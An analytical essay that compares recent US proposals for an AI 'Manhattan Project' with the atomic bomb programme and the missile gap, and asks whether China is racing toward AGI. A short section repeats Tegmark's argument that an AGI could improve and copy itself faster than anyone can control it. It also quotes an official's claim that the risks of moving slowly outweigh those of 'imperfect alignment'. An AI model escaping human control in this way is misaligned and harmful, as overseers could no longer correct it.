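The Commission asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It recommended that Congress give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the money to pay for them. Federal agencies mostly depend on money that Congress votes year by year, and a company about to build a data centre wants a customer who will still be paying when it opens. The Commission also recommended that Congress direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX Rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem".

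The DX rating belongs to the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, federal rules based on the Defense Production Act of 1950. When an agency places a rated order, an American supplier generally has to accept it and fill it ahead of ordinary commercial orders if it cannot deliver both on time. The supplier then puts the same rating on its own orders for parts and materials, so the priority passes down the supply chain. Most military orders carry the lower rating, DO. DX orders go ahead of those too, and the Defense Department reserves the DX rating for a few of its most urgent programmes. In 2007 it gave the rating to the armoured vehicles that protected American troops in Iraq from roadside bombs. The Manhattan Project had a wartime equivalent, which helped Fermi's group get the output of National Carbon's graphite furnaces in 1942.

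A priority rating changes the order in which a factory serves its customers, but does not by itself increase output. That helps a programme competing with other buyers for a scarce part, as the Manhattan Project competed with the makers of ships and tanks. The Commission's "ecosystem" is much broader than a single programme. If every chip, transformer and cooling unit for AI had a DX rating, AI companies would go ahead of hospitals and electric utilities but would still compete with one another. The rating could also do little to secure the most advanced chips, because in 2024 nearly all of them came from factories in Taiwan, where American priority rules do not apply.

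The recommendation contains no budget, deadline or lead agency. It also includes no secure site or rules for protecting AI models from theft, although the risk of theft was the best reason Aschenbrenner had given for a government project five months earlier. It amounts to a large purchasing programme for companies already trying to build AGI. The state had to start work on the atomic bomb itself in 1942 because no private firm was building one. By 2024 OpenAI and its competitors were pursuing AGI with their investors' money, and the Commission did not explain what the government would do that they could not, apart from giving them priority.

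The goal is also unclear. The Commission defined AGI as systems that are "as good as or better than" people across all cognitive domains and that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only equals people would meet the first half of this definition but not the second half, which is closer to what most writers call superintelligence. The builders of the first atomic bomb knew they had succeeded when it exploded in the New Mexico desert, but an official judging whether the AGI programme had reached its goal would first have to choose which half of the definition to apply.

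### A race with no named rival

The recommendation borrows the Manhattan Project's name and scale but mentions neither China nor the wartime fear of a German bomb that justified the original project. The word "racing" implies an opponent, and a commission that exists to study China almost certainly meant China, but the text offers no evidence that China is trying to build AGI. Einstein had given Roosevelt two signs of German interest in uranium, and Frisch and Peierls had explained why Britain should start even without proof of a German programme. The recommendation makes neither kind of argument.

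Elsewhere in the report, the Commission judged that the United States led China in most of what AI depends on, such as computing power and good algorithms, though China was advancing quickly and had found some ways around export controls. The physicists who wrote to Washington in 1941, by contrast, feared that Germany might be ahead of them. The Commission also wrote that China was seeking global dominance in a group of industries, including AI, batteries, aviation and robotics. A country can try to dominate those markets without attempting AGI.

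A country that is ahead can still have reason to hurry. The Commission's stated goal was "U.S. AGI leadership", which a government might want for economic reasons whatever China intended. On this reading, the recommendation does not depend on China having a crash programme. But then the Manhattan Project is a poor model, since many of its scientists joined to beat one particular enemy to a weapon, and it becomes much harder to argue that AI companies should be served before every other American customer.

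### Helberg's claim and the missile gap

When the report came out, one commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". A critic searched the 793-page report for evidence of this and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending an American race. The rest of the report's material on Chinese AI mostly described a government that wanted an industry able to withstand American restrictions.

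Helberg's claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's account of its own methods. Commissioner Leland Miller told ChinaTalk, in an interview about the following year's report, that staff commonly tell members the evidence does not support a point, and that what the Commission finally publishes is "evidence-based". Helberg made his claim to a news agency, so the staff did not have to approve it.

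The critic inferred that the Commission had probably found no evidence of a Chinese race because it had printed none. This goes a little too far, because the Commission puts some of its findings in a classified annex, where intelligence about a secret Chinese programme would belong. Even so, the Commission could have said publicly that it had such intelligence without describing it, and outside readers have only Helberg's word to go on.

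The critic's own evidence about China was thin too. Much of it came from the Chinese government's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and build an industry worth a trillion yuan. These look like ordinary industrial targets, but the plan is a poor guide to what Chinese leaders privately wanted in late 2024, after nearly everyone had changed their minds about AI. The person who raised this objection agreed that most people who followed the question thought China had not been racing so far, but worried that China might be deciding at that moment whether to start, based partly on how hostile the United States seemed.

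Chinese companies were certainly getting closer. Just after the Commission published its report, DeepSeek released a preview of R1, a model that works through problems step by step, and some readers took it as proof that China was not far behind. R1 was good evidence that Chinese companies were capable, but only weak evidence that the state was running a crash programme. Similarly, Hahn and Strassmann's discovery of fission in Berlin had shown that Germany had excellent scientists, but not that it was building a bomb.

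The report also contained elementary mistakes about AI. It referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and described the company OpenAI as a model. Nobody with much knowledge of the field can have checked the draft, which is embarrassing for a report calling for a national effort. However, the mistakes have no bearing on whether China was racing to build AGI.

The critic compared Helberg's claim with the "missile gap". In the late 1950s American defence officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. The warning helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency in 1960 and justified a large military build-up. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens.

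The comparison with the missile gap works as a warning about unchecked claims, but it describes the rival less well. The Soviet Union really was building intercontinental missiles and had tested one before the United States did. American officials were wrong about the number. A misperceived race, in which one side believes it is competing but the supposed rival is not making a serious attempt, is a bigger mistake, and the wartime fear of a German bomb is a closer example of that. Satellites could photograph missile sites, so the Americans learned the truth within a few years. Finding out whether a few hundred researchers in China have orders to build AGI would be much harder. Kennedy's government also went on to enlarge its missile force well after it knew that the gap did not exist.

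### Why not an Apollo programme?

Some readers wondered why the Commission had not taken the Apollo programme as its model. Apollo was also a government crash programme against a rival, and private companies built most of its hardware under contract, much as the Commission proposed for AGI. But NASA was a civilian agency that worked largely in public and was not building a weapon. The Commission's two measures do not require secrecy or military use, apart from the Defense Department's role in assigning the rating. The name "Manhattan Project" suggests both, however, and other governments would hear it before they read the terms.

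The objector who criticised the evidence about China thought that any American call to race should come with a promise to share the benefits with the whole world, because countries that expect the technology to be used against them have little choice but to race too. The recommendation contains no such promise, though an Apollo-style programme could have included one fairly easily.

Apollo also complicates the argument for openness. Kennedy announced the goal of a Moon landing in May 1961, but the Soviet government did not formally commit to one until August 1964. This order of events fits the idea that declaring a race can bring a rival into it, although it does not prove that the American announcement caused the Soviet decision. The Soviets then worked in secret, failed, and denied until 1989 that they had tried. An American who relied on Soviet public statements in 1968 to conclude that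 nobody was racing to the Moon would have been wrong. China's public statements in 2024 call for the same caution.

### Safety and the "suicide race"

The recommendation contains no measure for making AGI safe. Aschenbrenner had wanted a lead over China partly so that the United States could pause for some months to fix a dangerous problem. The Commission asked for speed and priority, but did not say what the programme should do if its engineers could not control what they had built.

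The physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, replied that an AGI race is a "suicide race". He reasoned that any system better than people at general problem-solving would also be better at AI research. It could therefore improve and copy itself very fast, and nobody knows how to control such a system. The Commission's definition supports his claim about AI research, because it describes a system that surpasses the sharpest minds at every task.

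If Tegmark is right, it hardly matters whether China is racing, because the winner would lose control of AGI just as the loser would. His objection therefore does not depend on what happened in Germany, and even perfect intelligence about China's AI work would not answer it. It does assume that the control problem will still be unsolved when AGI arrives. A supporter of a government project could reply that it would be the best place to solve that problem, with enough money and no domestic competitors to rush the work. This is reasonable, but the Commission would have had to include safety research in the programme.

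### What became of the proposal

The Commission's advice has a mixed record. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, summarising the 2024 trade proposals in *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations*, remarked that such recommendations often lead to nothing, though it thought the incoming Trump administration might advance some of them. In 2018 Congress adopted many of the Commission's 2017 proposals for screening foreign investment, and Kuiken credits the Commission with the idea for the BIOSECURE Act, a biotechnology bill that had not yet passed when he spoke to ChinaTalk. These proposals concerned rules for companies, which cost the government little, whereas a Manhattan Project for AGI would have needed a very large appropriation and a new organisation.

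Two years later, Zoë Baird's *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026) described Congress and the president in October as "far from consensus" on the government's role in AI and proposed a new bipartisan commission. Baird was concerned about a different danger from the one in the 2024 report. By then the leaders of the main AI companies were themselves warning of catastrophe and asking for a slowdown and regulation.

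The November elections gave the Democrats majorities in both chambers. Lawmakers were promising to investigate AI companies, data centres and chip sales, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and critics in both parties were pressing for tighter chip export controls. The executive branch had meanwhile taken up the Manhattan Project comparison for its own Genesis Mission.

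The Commission did not repeat the proposal in the public part of its next report. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) begins by recommending a single agency to run export controls and sanctions. On AI, the Commission wanted tracking technology for advanced chips to catch smuggling, and it wanted Chinese customers to be able to rent the more powerful permitted chips through the cloud but not buy them. These measures would slow China down rather than speed up the United States, as the 2024 programme would have. The eighth recommendation, on competition with China in advanced technology, is classified and could possibly include an AGI programme.

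The Commission also described a race in its eleventh recommendation, which concerns quantum computers. These machines can do certain calculations far faster than ordinary computers, and a powerful enough one could break much of the encryption that protects communications today. The Commission proposed a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030. In making the recommendation, it presumed "that China is actively racing" to build a code-breaking machine and was probably concealing its most advanced work.

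The Commission was franker here than in its case for AGI, because it stated its assumption and gave a reason for acting on it: the first country to succeed might gain an irreversible advantage. Frisch and Peierls had reasoned in much the same way. But anyone who presumes concealment can treat a lack of evidence as a sign of good hiding, as Oppenheimer nearly did with a German paper in 1944. The quantum plan limits the damage from such a mistake, because part of the money would go to encryption that quantum computers cannot break, which would benefit the country even if China turned out not to be racing. The AGI recommendation had no comparable part.

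The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published in November 2026, has a chapter on China's attempt to control AI "from Wafer to Weights". A Taiwanese news account, 聯合新聞網's *美國會報告：中國結合多重手段 加大對台施壓* (2026), says the report makes 30 recommendations, including protection for sensitive data, more chip production and help for Taiwan. It does not mention an AGI programme, but it describes only a few of the recommendations. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), the Commission also reported that the Chinese military was seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips and that China still had far less computing power, mainly because of export controls. The attempts to buy chips are evidence that the Chinese military wants AI, a weaker claim than Helberg's.

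Two days after that report, the chairmen of two House committees chose a different precedent. Their joint report on Chinese AI models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) opens with Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese makers of telephone-network equipment. The House intelligence committee warned against both firms in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to pay for the consequences. The chairmen feared the same thing was happening with Chinese models that anyone can download and that many American businesses already use. They wanted an American alternative that could compete on price and performance, better tracking of which models companies run, and penalties for firms that illicitly copy American models. They believed much of China's apparent progress came from such copying.

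## The Trump administration's comparison with the Manhattan Project

Congress had not acted on the Commission's proposal when the executive branch took up the same comparison. Chris Wright, a former fracking executive, became energy secretary in February 2025, spent part of his first month touring the national laboratories at Los Alamos, Sandia and Oak Ridge, and announced a second Manhattan Project. Los Alamos and Oak Ridge began as sites of the first, and Sandia grew out of Los Alamos.

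### Wright's "Manhattan Project 2"

On 24 February Wright met reporters outside Robert Oppenheimer's old house in Los Alamos. He called AI "the next Manhattan Project" and said it would be "equally harrowing" for the United States to come second, according to Laskey's *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As 'The Next Manhattan Project'*. He described the original project as a "moonshot" to get a nuclear weapon before America's enemies. The next day, in an Albuquerque Journal opinion piece that his department reprinted as *Secretary Wright Emphasizes Importance of AI Leadership, Nuclear Modernization* (2025), he recalled the fear that Nazi Germany might get the bomb first and presented AI as the next race.

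Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a news conference at Oak Ridge on 28 February, "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2," and added that winning was as critical as it had been the first time, the Tennessee radio station WPLN reported. He asked his listeners to imagine today's world if the Nazis had built the bomb first, according to Biefeldt (2025) in *DOE Secretary Chris Wright visits ORNL*. In July he posted on X that the AI race was "the second Manhattan project", The Hill reported in *Trump Energy secretary*.

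Like the émigré physicists, Wright argued from fear of a rival and used the German bomb to do it, but he made only half of their argument. Einstein, Frisch and Peierls had also tried to show that a German bomb was likely enough to act on. When Wright asked people to imagine a Nazi bomb, he reminded them how terrible it would have been, which nobody disputes. On AI, he likewise talked about the consequences of coming second but offered no evidence of how close China was.

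The history also weakens his example. The German Army gave up on a wartime bomb early in 1942, so the Nazis would very probably not have had one even if the United States had never built its own. Germany had already surrendered by July 1945, when the first American bomb was ready to test, and the United States used its bombs on Japan. Wright could correctly answer that nobody in Washington knew in 1942 what the German Army had decided. That defends the decision to start the Manhattan Project, but it doesn't show that America narrowly won a race.

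It is also unclear what second place in AI would mean. In 1945 it could have meant facing Hitler's bomb without a deterrent. If advanced AI gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage, as Aschenbrenner expects, "equally harrowing" is a fair description. But if AI proves useful mostly to industry and science, the country in second place would still get most of the benefit. Wright mentioned defence, economics and science together and did not say which he had in mind.

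According to WUOT's *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2* (2025), his immediate aim at Oak Ridge was to develop nuclear energy, mainly to power AI, and he told his audience that the country should not be afraid of consuming energy to win the "AI arms race". This aim was more modest than a new Manhattan Project, but the comparison fits reasonably well here, since the wartime plants at Oak Ridge also needed an enormous amount of electricity.

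The event that brought Energy Secretary Wright to Oak Ridge fits the comparison badly, because the government's laboratories were testing technology that companies had already made rather than inventing it themselves, as they had in the 1940s. The department's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025) reports that more than 1,000 scientists at nine national laboratories spent a day trying out commercial AI models on their research problems. OpenAI co-hosted the session, and its co-founder Greg Brockman stood beside Wright at the news conference. Anthropic also took part, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* (2025).

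### What the Genesis Mission builds

On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14363, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The order begins with the claim that America is "in a race for global technology dominance in the development of artificial intelligence" and calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Trump said he chose this example because the Manhattan Project was instrumental to victory in the Second World War and was a basis for the Energy Department and its laboratories, which would carry out the new mission.

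The second reason concerns the department's origins, not any rival. The order names no rival country and doesn't mention Germany or the fear of a Nazi bomb. The race it describes is for dominance, which a country might want even if no enemy threatened it. Wright's speeches contain at least part of the 1939 argument, but the order uses the Manhattan Project only as a measure of how big and how urgent the effort should be.

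The Mission aims to apply AI to scientific research. The order directed the energy secretary to set up an American Science and Security Platform, which would combine the government's supercomputers, secure cloud computing, and the large collections of scientific data that federal agencies have paid for over decades. Researchers would use the platform to train foundation models for particular sciences. A foundation model is a large AI model that is trained once on a broad body of data and can then be adapted to many tasks. The order also calls for AI agents that test hypotheses and for robotic laboratories in which AI directs the experiments.

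Darío Gil, the former director of IBM Research who leads the Mission, explained one way this might work. The laboratories already run detailed simulations of systems such as fusion reactors on supercomputers. A model trained on the results could learn to predict the outcome of a simulation, so researchers could skip many of the slow runs. Gil called the whole system an "internet of science," Broadband Breakfast reported in *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026).

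The Energy Department set a goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, according to McKenzie (2025). By June 2026 the department's chief of staff, Carl Coe, was talking about doubling the output of the country's research spending in five years. He also called the Genesis Mission "on par with" the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, as MeriTalk reported in *DOE to Unveil First Genesis Mission Awards July 22* (2026). There is no agreed way to measure the output of science, so it will be hard to tell whether either target has been met.

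The order gave the secretary 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days, until late August 2026, to "seek to demonstrate" a first working version of the platform on at least one of them. The department chose 26 challenges, including fusion energy, quantum computing and new medicines. In March 2026 it offered $293 million to teams from laboratories, universities and companies. It received about 5,000 proposals, while a large call usually gets a few hundred. Coe had expected to fund perhaps 50 at first, but in July the department picked nearly 300, according to *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026).

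This looks much more like an ordinary research competition than like Los Alamos. The 293 million dollars is about a seventh of what the Manhattan Project cost, without adjusting for eighty years of inflation, and about what Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon together planned to spend on capital projects every three and a half hours in 2026. The total is larger, because the department has other spending on the Mission, such as its supercomputers, and Japan agreed to a five-year, billion-dollar partnership. However, the president cannot appropriate money, and in seven places the order makes some or all of the work depend on available appropriations.

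The Commission's AGI programme depended on new money and multiyear contracts, which a president cannot provide alone, and on a top priority rating for the AI supply chain. The Genesis order contains none of these measures and does not mention AGI. It does include rules for vetting users, protecting classified data and enforcing export controls, which the Commission left out. It also encourages international scientific collaboration, which would be unusual in a race to build a weapon.

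### No known government AGI project

By December 2026 the United States had no publicly known government project to build AGI. The Genesis Mission works with Microsoft, Google, AMD, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, and it needs the large AI supercomputers that such companies own. The companies trying to build AGI were still working separately, with money from investors and customers. Mint's opinion article *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls the two efforts polar opposites for this reason. The government started the bomb project, ran it from beginning to end, and understood the science it was paying for.

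The lack of an announcement proves little by itself, because the Manhattan Project was secret too. But large secret projects leave gaps that outsiders can notice. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because their papers on fission had disappeared from the journals. A secret AGI project in 2026 would have needed many of the field's best-known researchers and a great deal of computing power, but competing companies plainly still had both.

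The government could still turn the Genesis Mission into something closer to The Project that Aschenbrenner proposed. The order establishing the Mission refers to a "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization", which covers more than applying existing models to chemistry. A secure platform with vetted users and government supercomputers would provide part of what he wanted. But training a leading general model would take far more money than the Mission has received, and its leaders have publicly described it as a tool for scientists.

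### Objections to the comparison

Rebecca Gibbons, who studies nuclear politics, treats Wright's phrase and the Commission's recommendation as examples of a broader habit. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), published in War on the Rocks, she writes that the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons has won out over about fifty others. She grants that it is useful in one respect, since an American president can order a nuclear launch alone and the head of an AI company can likewise make a decision that harms millions of people. With AI, the harm comes later, after a company has released a model and people have misused it, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent of such a release.

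Gibbons thinks analysts have neglected three parts of the analogy: the framing of AI as a Manhattan Project, safety, and the question of who gives the orders. She concludes that the US government needs space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. The administration instead stresses urgency. Gil told an audience in April 2026 that "the only thing we don't have a luxury on is time", as Liu (2026) reported in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. Whether the government can take the time Gibbons asks for depends on how close its rivals are, which no analogy can establish.

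The historian Adam Tooze, who wrote a well-known study of the Nazi economy, objected to the comparison in the Financial Times in October 2026. He thinks the White House invokes the Manhattan Project because it makes AI sound urgent and dramatic while also reassuring people. In this picture, the brightest scientists of a generation helped defeat fascism, and Oppenheimer gave serious expression to the moral doubts about the bomb. Tooze finds the picture too clean. The first atomic bombs could destroy a city, but weapons that could destroy a civilisation came only with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. The comparison therefore lends the prestige of the 1940s project to a technology whose makers sometimes talk about the end of humanity.

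His main objection concerns political economy. The Manhattan Project was a model of state-led industrial policy, whereas AI developed in private companies, out of the technical and commercial logic of search engines and advertising. The technology companies first funded it with their own cash, and then increasingly through Wall Street. The people in charge are executives with large conflicts of interest. Unlike Szilard, they have market share to protect, so when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of catastrophe and asked to pace the technology, many people immediately suspected a commercial motive.

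Tooze is right about the origins of AI, which are the most important difference between the two cases. The difference also matters for safety. In 1945 the government could decide how fast to go because it owned the laboratories, but in 2026 it would have had to persuade, regulate or buy out competing companies. Tooze does not mention the German programme, though it would have helped his argument. The Manhattan Project story is reassuring partly because of the belief that the scientists had to build the bomb before Hitler did, and that belief looks much weaker given how little Germany was doing.

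Li Yan made a different case in *America's Genesis Mission* (2025), published soon after Trump signed the order. Li directs an institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations in Beijing, which Western analysts link to China's Ministry of State Security. Li argues that the Manhattan Project worked because it concentrated resources on one breakthrough, in secret, in a war with a clear enemy. AI, in Li's account, advances through constant small improvements in data, algorithms and computing power, and its value comes from spreading through the whole economy. Li adds that no country can keep a monopoly on AI because talent and capital move across borders. Drawing on a Chinese proverb, Li compares copying the Manhattan Project to planting a southern fruit in the north.

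Much of this is sensible, but Li's point about monopoly is weaker than Li suggests, because the American monopoly on the bomb lasted only four years. Li also describes Trump's order as an admission that American science is lagging behind China, but the order contains no such statement. An analyst in Li's position has an obvious reason to tell Americans that they are misreading the competition. Li does not deny that the competition exists, though, and describes it as a "protracted war" across the whole of the technology, from research to industry, rather than a sprint.

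### Talent and research money

Burnham and Fixler (2025), in *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons*, accept the comparison but think the administration has drawn the wrong lesson from it. They work at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China. They attribute the bomb to decades of government spending on basic science, openness among allies such as Britain, and America's ability to attract the physicists whom the Nazis drove out, rather than to three years of frantic work. They think China has learned this lesson and is investing steadily in talent and research while America forgets it.

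The comparison's point about talent holds up very well, since refugees wrote the memorandum that showed how a bomb could work. But Germany still had Heisenberg, Hahn and other excellent scientists, and it lacked the industrial effort. Openness also helped Moscow, since Fuchs, another refugee, was spying for it.

The part about steady government money gets the order of events wrong. Before the war, the federal government spent little on university physics. The phrase "endless frontier", which Burnham and Fixler use for America's approach to science, comes from a report that Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's science adviser, delivered in July 1945. As Tooze points out, the Manhattan Project helped start the age of government-funded big science. Steady funding may be good policy, but the history of the bomb supports it mostly through what came afterwards.

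Their point is stronger as criticism of the administration's budget. While promoting the Genesis Mission, the White House asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's basic research, from about 8.8 billion dollars to 4.0 billion for 2027. The proposed cut is about sixteen times the 293 million dollars for Genesis. Asad Ramzanali, a science official under President Biden, welcomed the Genesis money but told Liu he worried about the cuts proposed alongside it. Li points out the same contradiction and adds that Trump's limited time in office makes it harder to sustain a project that needs many years of stable funding.

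### How the administration could answer

The administration's best defence starts with the wording of Trump's order, which compares the two efforts in "urgency and ambition". Showing that AI is unlike a bomb, or that companies invented it, does not contradict that comparison. The Mission also takes account of AI's private origin by bringing the companies' models and computers to the government's scientists and data, without trying to replace the companies. As for talent, the order provides for fellowships and apprenticeships, and the Energy Department's first call for proposals drew responses from all 50 states. *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (July 2026) claims that the department is building the next generation of American scientists.

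A good answer to the German precedent can also be inferred from the Mission's design, though no official seems to have given it. If the platform works, America would have better materials, cheaper energy experiments and faster drug research even if China turned out not to be racing at all, so it would have lost little by misperceiving a race. The Manhattan Project lacked this advantage because its product was a bomb, whether or not Germany was building one.

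This answer depends on the Mission's money being additional to other research funding. If the Mission draws funds away from other research, acting on a mistaken belief in a race would deprive the country of that research. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Gil denied reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. Congress also makes the final decision on the proposed cuts to the National Science Foundation, which described its work as complementary to the Energy Department's.

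The answer does not address the administration's other appeals to an AI race. Vice President JD Vance warned that if America paused AI development to work on safety, it could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." When ordering AI into military systems, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) quotes both men as examples of how the idea of a race is used to justify light regulation. Like Wright's question about the Nazis, Vance's warning describes how bad defeat would be but not how likely it is.

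Hegseth at least compared two risks, which is the right kind of argument. But his conclusion, like much of the 2026 dispute over slowing down, depends on how close China is. If China is close behind and would use a lead ruthlessly, accepting some danger could be reasonable. If China is not close behind, the United States would be deploying systems it cannot fully control when it could have moved more slowly and stayed ahead.

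## The argument that the Allies raced a rival that was not racing

Two years before the congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI, critics of AI races were already asking whether the rival was racing. In 2022 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argued that American experts had twice pushed their country into a "sprint", its word for a crash programme, against a rival that was not sprinting. The first sprint was for the atomic bomb, and the second was for long-range missiles in the late 1950s, in response to a supposed missile gap. On this view, the Manhattan Project did not deter Germany, which had no bomb, and mainly brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner.

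The Bulletin accepted that some arms races answer real threats, and it called China and Russia dangerous. But it wanted policymakers to distrust claims that a race is under way and to gather good intelligence before acting on them. Its evidence about AI mostly concerned who was ahead, such as American and allied control over the supply of advanced chips. That evidence is now four years old, and a lead does not show that the other side isn't trying, so the historical argument has aged better.

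### Szilard and Ellsberg

The history is unsettling partly because the people who made the mistake seemed the least likely to start an arms race. Szilard tried to keep his idea of a chain reaction secret for six years. When Fermi's reactor first ran, he shook Fermi's hand and told him the day would go down as a black one in human history. In July 1945 about 70 scientists signed his petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender. Yet Szilard had done more than almost anyone to get the project started, because he feared Germany would stay ahead.

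Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, had a similar experience. As a schoolboy in 1944 he wrote an essay against atomic weapons. In 1958 he joined the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, and read secret estimates that the Soviet Union might have several hundred intercontinental missiles within two or three years, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. He worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer. He and a colleague, both in their late twenties, did not join RAND's generous pension scheme because they doubted they would live to collect from it.

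In 1961 new intelligence showed that there was no missile gap. Ellsberg wrote in his 2017 memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*, that he and his colleagues had been working "on a wrong problem, countering an illusory threat". He was shaken by how few missiles the Soviets had, and also because their leaders had not made a crash effort to build more, though for about three years one might have given them a force able to disarm the United States. This made him doubt his assumption that, like Hitler, they wanted to conquer the world.

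The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The Bulletin cites Missy Cummings, an AI expert, who fears the same thing in AI, because a country can fake an advance fairly easily and others may then spend heavily to match something that does not exist. Germany never bluffed like this about its uranium work. The Allies became frightened because of fragments of true information, such as the ban on uranium sales and the messages about Heisenberg, so a country can end up racing alone even when its rival hasn't lied.

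Szilard's and Ellsberg's mistakes matter to policy only if expert advice made a difference. For the bomb it probably did, because American officials moved slowly until physicists pressed them. The case is weaker for missiles, which the Air Force wanted anyway. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, published in December 2026, draws the lesson that scientists have considerable influence and so carry a moral and political responsibility. AI researchers have influence too, because a crash programme would need them, but it may be shrinking. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, found it strange how little of the programming he still did himself, according to Olson, in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*

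### A false belief and a reasonable decision

The Bulletin regards the belief that Germany was racing to build a bomb as false and its result as harmful. But it concedes that the American scientists were "surely right" to advocate and lead the sprint in 1942, given how little they knew about the German programme.

We can judge a decision by its outcome or by the information that the person had or could reasonably have got, and the two judgments often differ. A ship's captain who heads for port after a storm warning makes a good decision, even if the storm misses his route and he loses a day. The German-bomb precedent plainly involves a bad outcome, but whether it also involves a bad decision depends on what the Allies could have known.

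The Bulletin adds that Einstein and Szilard later called their involvement the greatest mistake of their lives. For Einstein, the best-known evidence is a note by the chemist Linus Pauling about a conversation they had in 1954. According to Pauling, Einstein called signing the letter to Roosevelt his one great mistake, but said there had been some justification because the Germans might have made the bomb. On this account, Einstein regretted the outcome but still thought he had had a reason to sign.

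The Bulletin borrows the term "suboptimal arming" from the political scientist Charles Glaser, who applies it when a state's build-up is "poorly matched to its security environment". The Manhattan Project fits that description if judged by the facts, since Germany had no crash programme, but not if judged by what a careful government could have established. The Bulletin allows that a mistaken sprint need not be suboptimal, which suggests that it uses the second, more lenient reading.

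Some critics go further and argue that nobody should call for a sprint to AGI without high confidence that a rival is already sprinting. This is hard to reconcile with the concession that the scientists were right given what they knew. Frisch and Peierls had no proof of a German project, so under this rule they should have kept quiet, and Einstein probably should have too. A critic who holds both views needs a reason why AI is different from the bomb.

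If building AI is itself very dangerous, that could be a reason to require much better evidence of a rival before accepting the danger. But this is a claim about AI, and the history of the German programme provides no evidence for it.

### Whether the German threat had already gone

A harsher version of the argument appeared in 2025, after the Energy Department called on social media for a new Manhattan Project. According to Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*, the German threat "had largely subsided by the time the Manhattan Project gathered momentum", because Germany had already abandoned its efforts to build a bomb. If so, the scientists' reason for working on the bomb was out of date almost from the beginning.

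The argument's chronology is correct. The German Army gave up on a wartime bomb some months before the Manhattan Project formally began, so the Allies spent nearly all of the project's money after that decision.

But the Allies decided to build the bomb while the German decision was still open. Roosevelt approved the atomic programme in October 1941, eight weeks before the German Army first asked its scientists for a schedule. The threat faded later, while the Allies were building the bomb.

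Saying that Germany "abandoned" a bomb also makes the change sound more visible than it was. The Army had lost interest in a weapon for this war, but German scientists continued their reactor experiments until 1945 and kept asking Norway for heavy water. A spy who counted the shipments in 1943 would have correctly concluded that the uranium project was still active. The danger fell sharply in 1942, but the Allies had no firm proof of this for more than two years. The Common Dreams essay partly acknowledges this by calling the need to beat Germany a "perceived imperative", but its verdict still rests on what people learned later.

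The essay uses the Frisch–Peierls memorandum less fairly. It quotes the warning that the bomb would probably kill large numbers of civilians and so might be "unsuitable as a weapon", but omits the rest of the sentence, "for use by this country", and the case for a counter-threat that follows. A reader who knew the memorandum only from this essay would think it advised against building the bomb, when Frisch and Peierls were urging Britain to start at once.

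The essay also denies that anyone today can invoke "an existential adversary" as the Allies did. It gives no evidence about China to support this, and Energy Secretary Wright gave none for the opposite view.

### The same reasoning among AI developers

The memorandum remains the best reply to the critics, because its argument required only that a German programme be possible. The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita uses it to explain why many people at AI companies go on building superintelligence despite believing that it might destroy civilisation. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) looks for their reasons in Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb. He finds several, including national prestige, an inability to believe that the worst could happen, and the argument that the enemy will build it otherwise.

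Tallarita follows the memorandum's argument step by step to show how two men who thought the weapon nearly unusable came to recommend it. He finds their argument eerily similar to what AI developers say now, and concludes that if superintelligence is feasible, people are extremely likely to build it.

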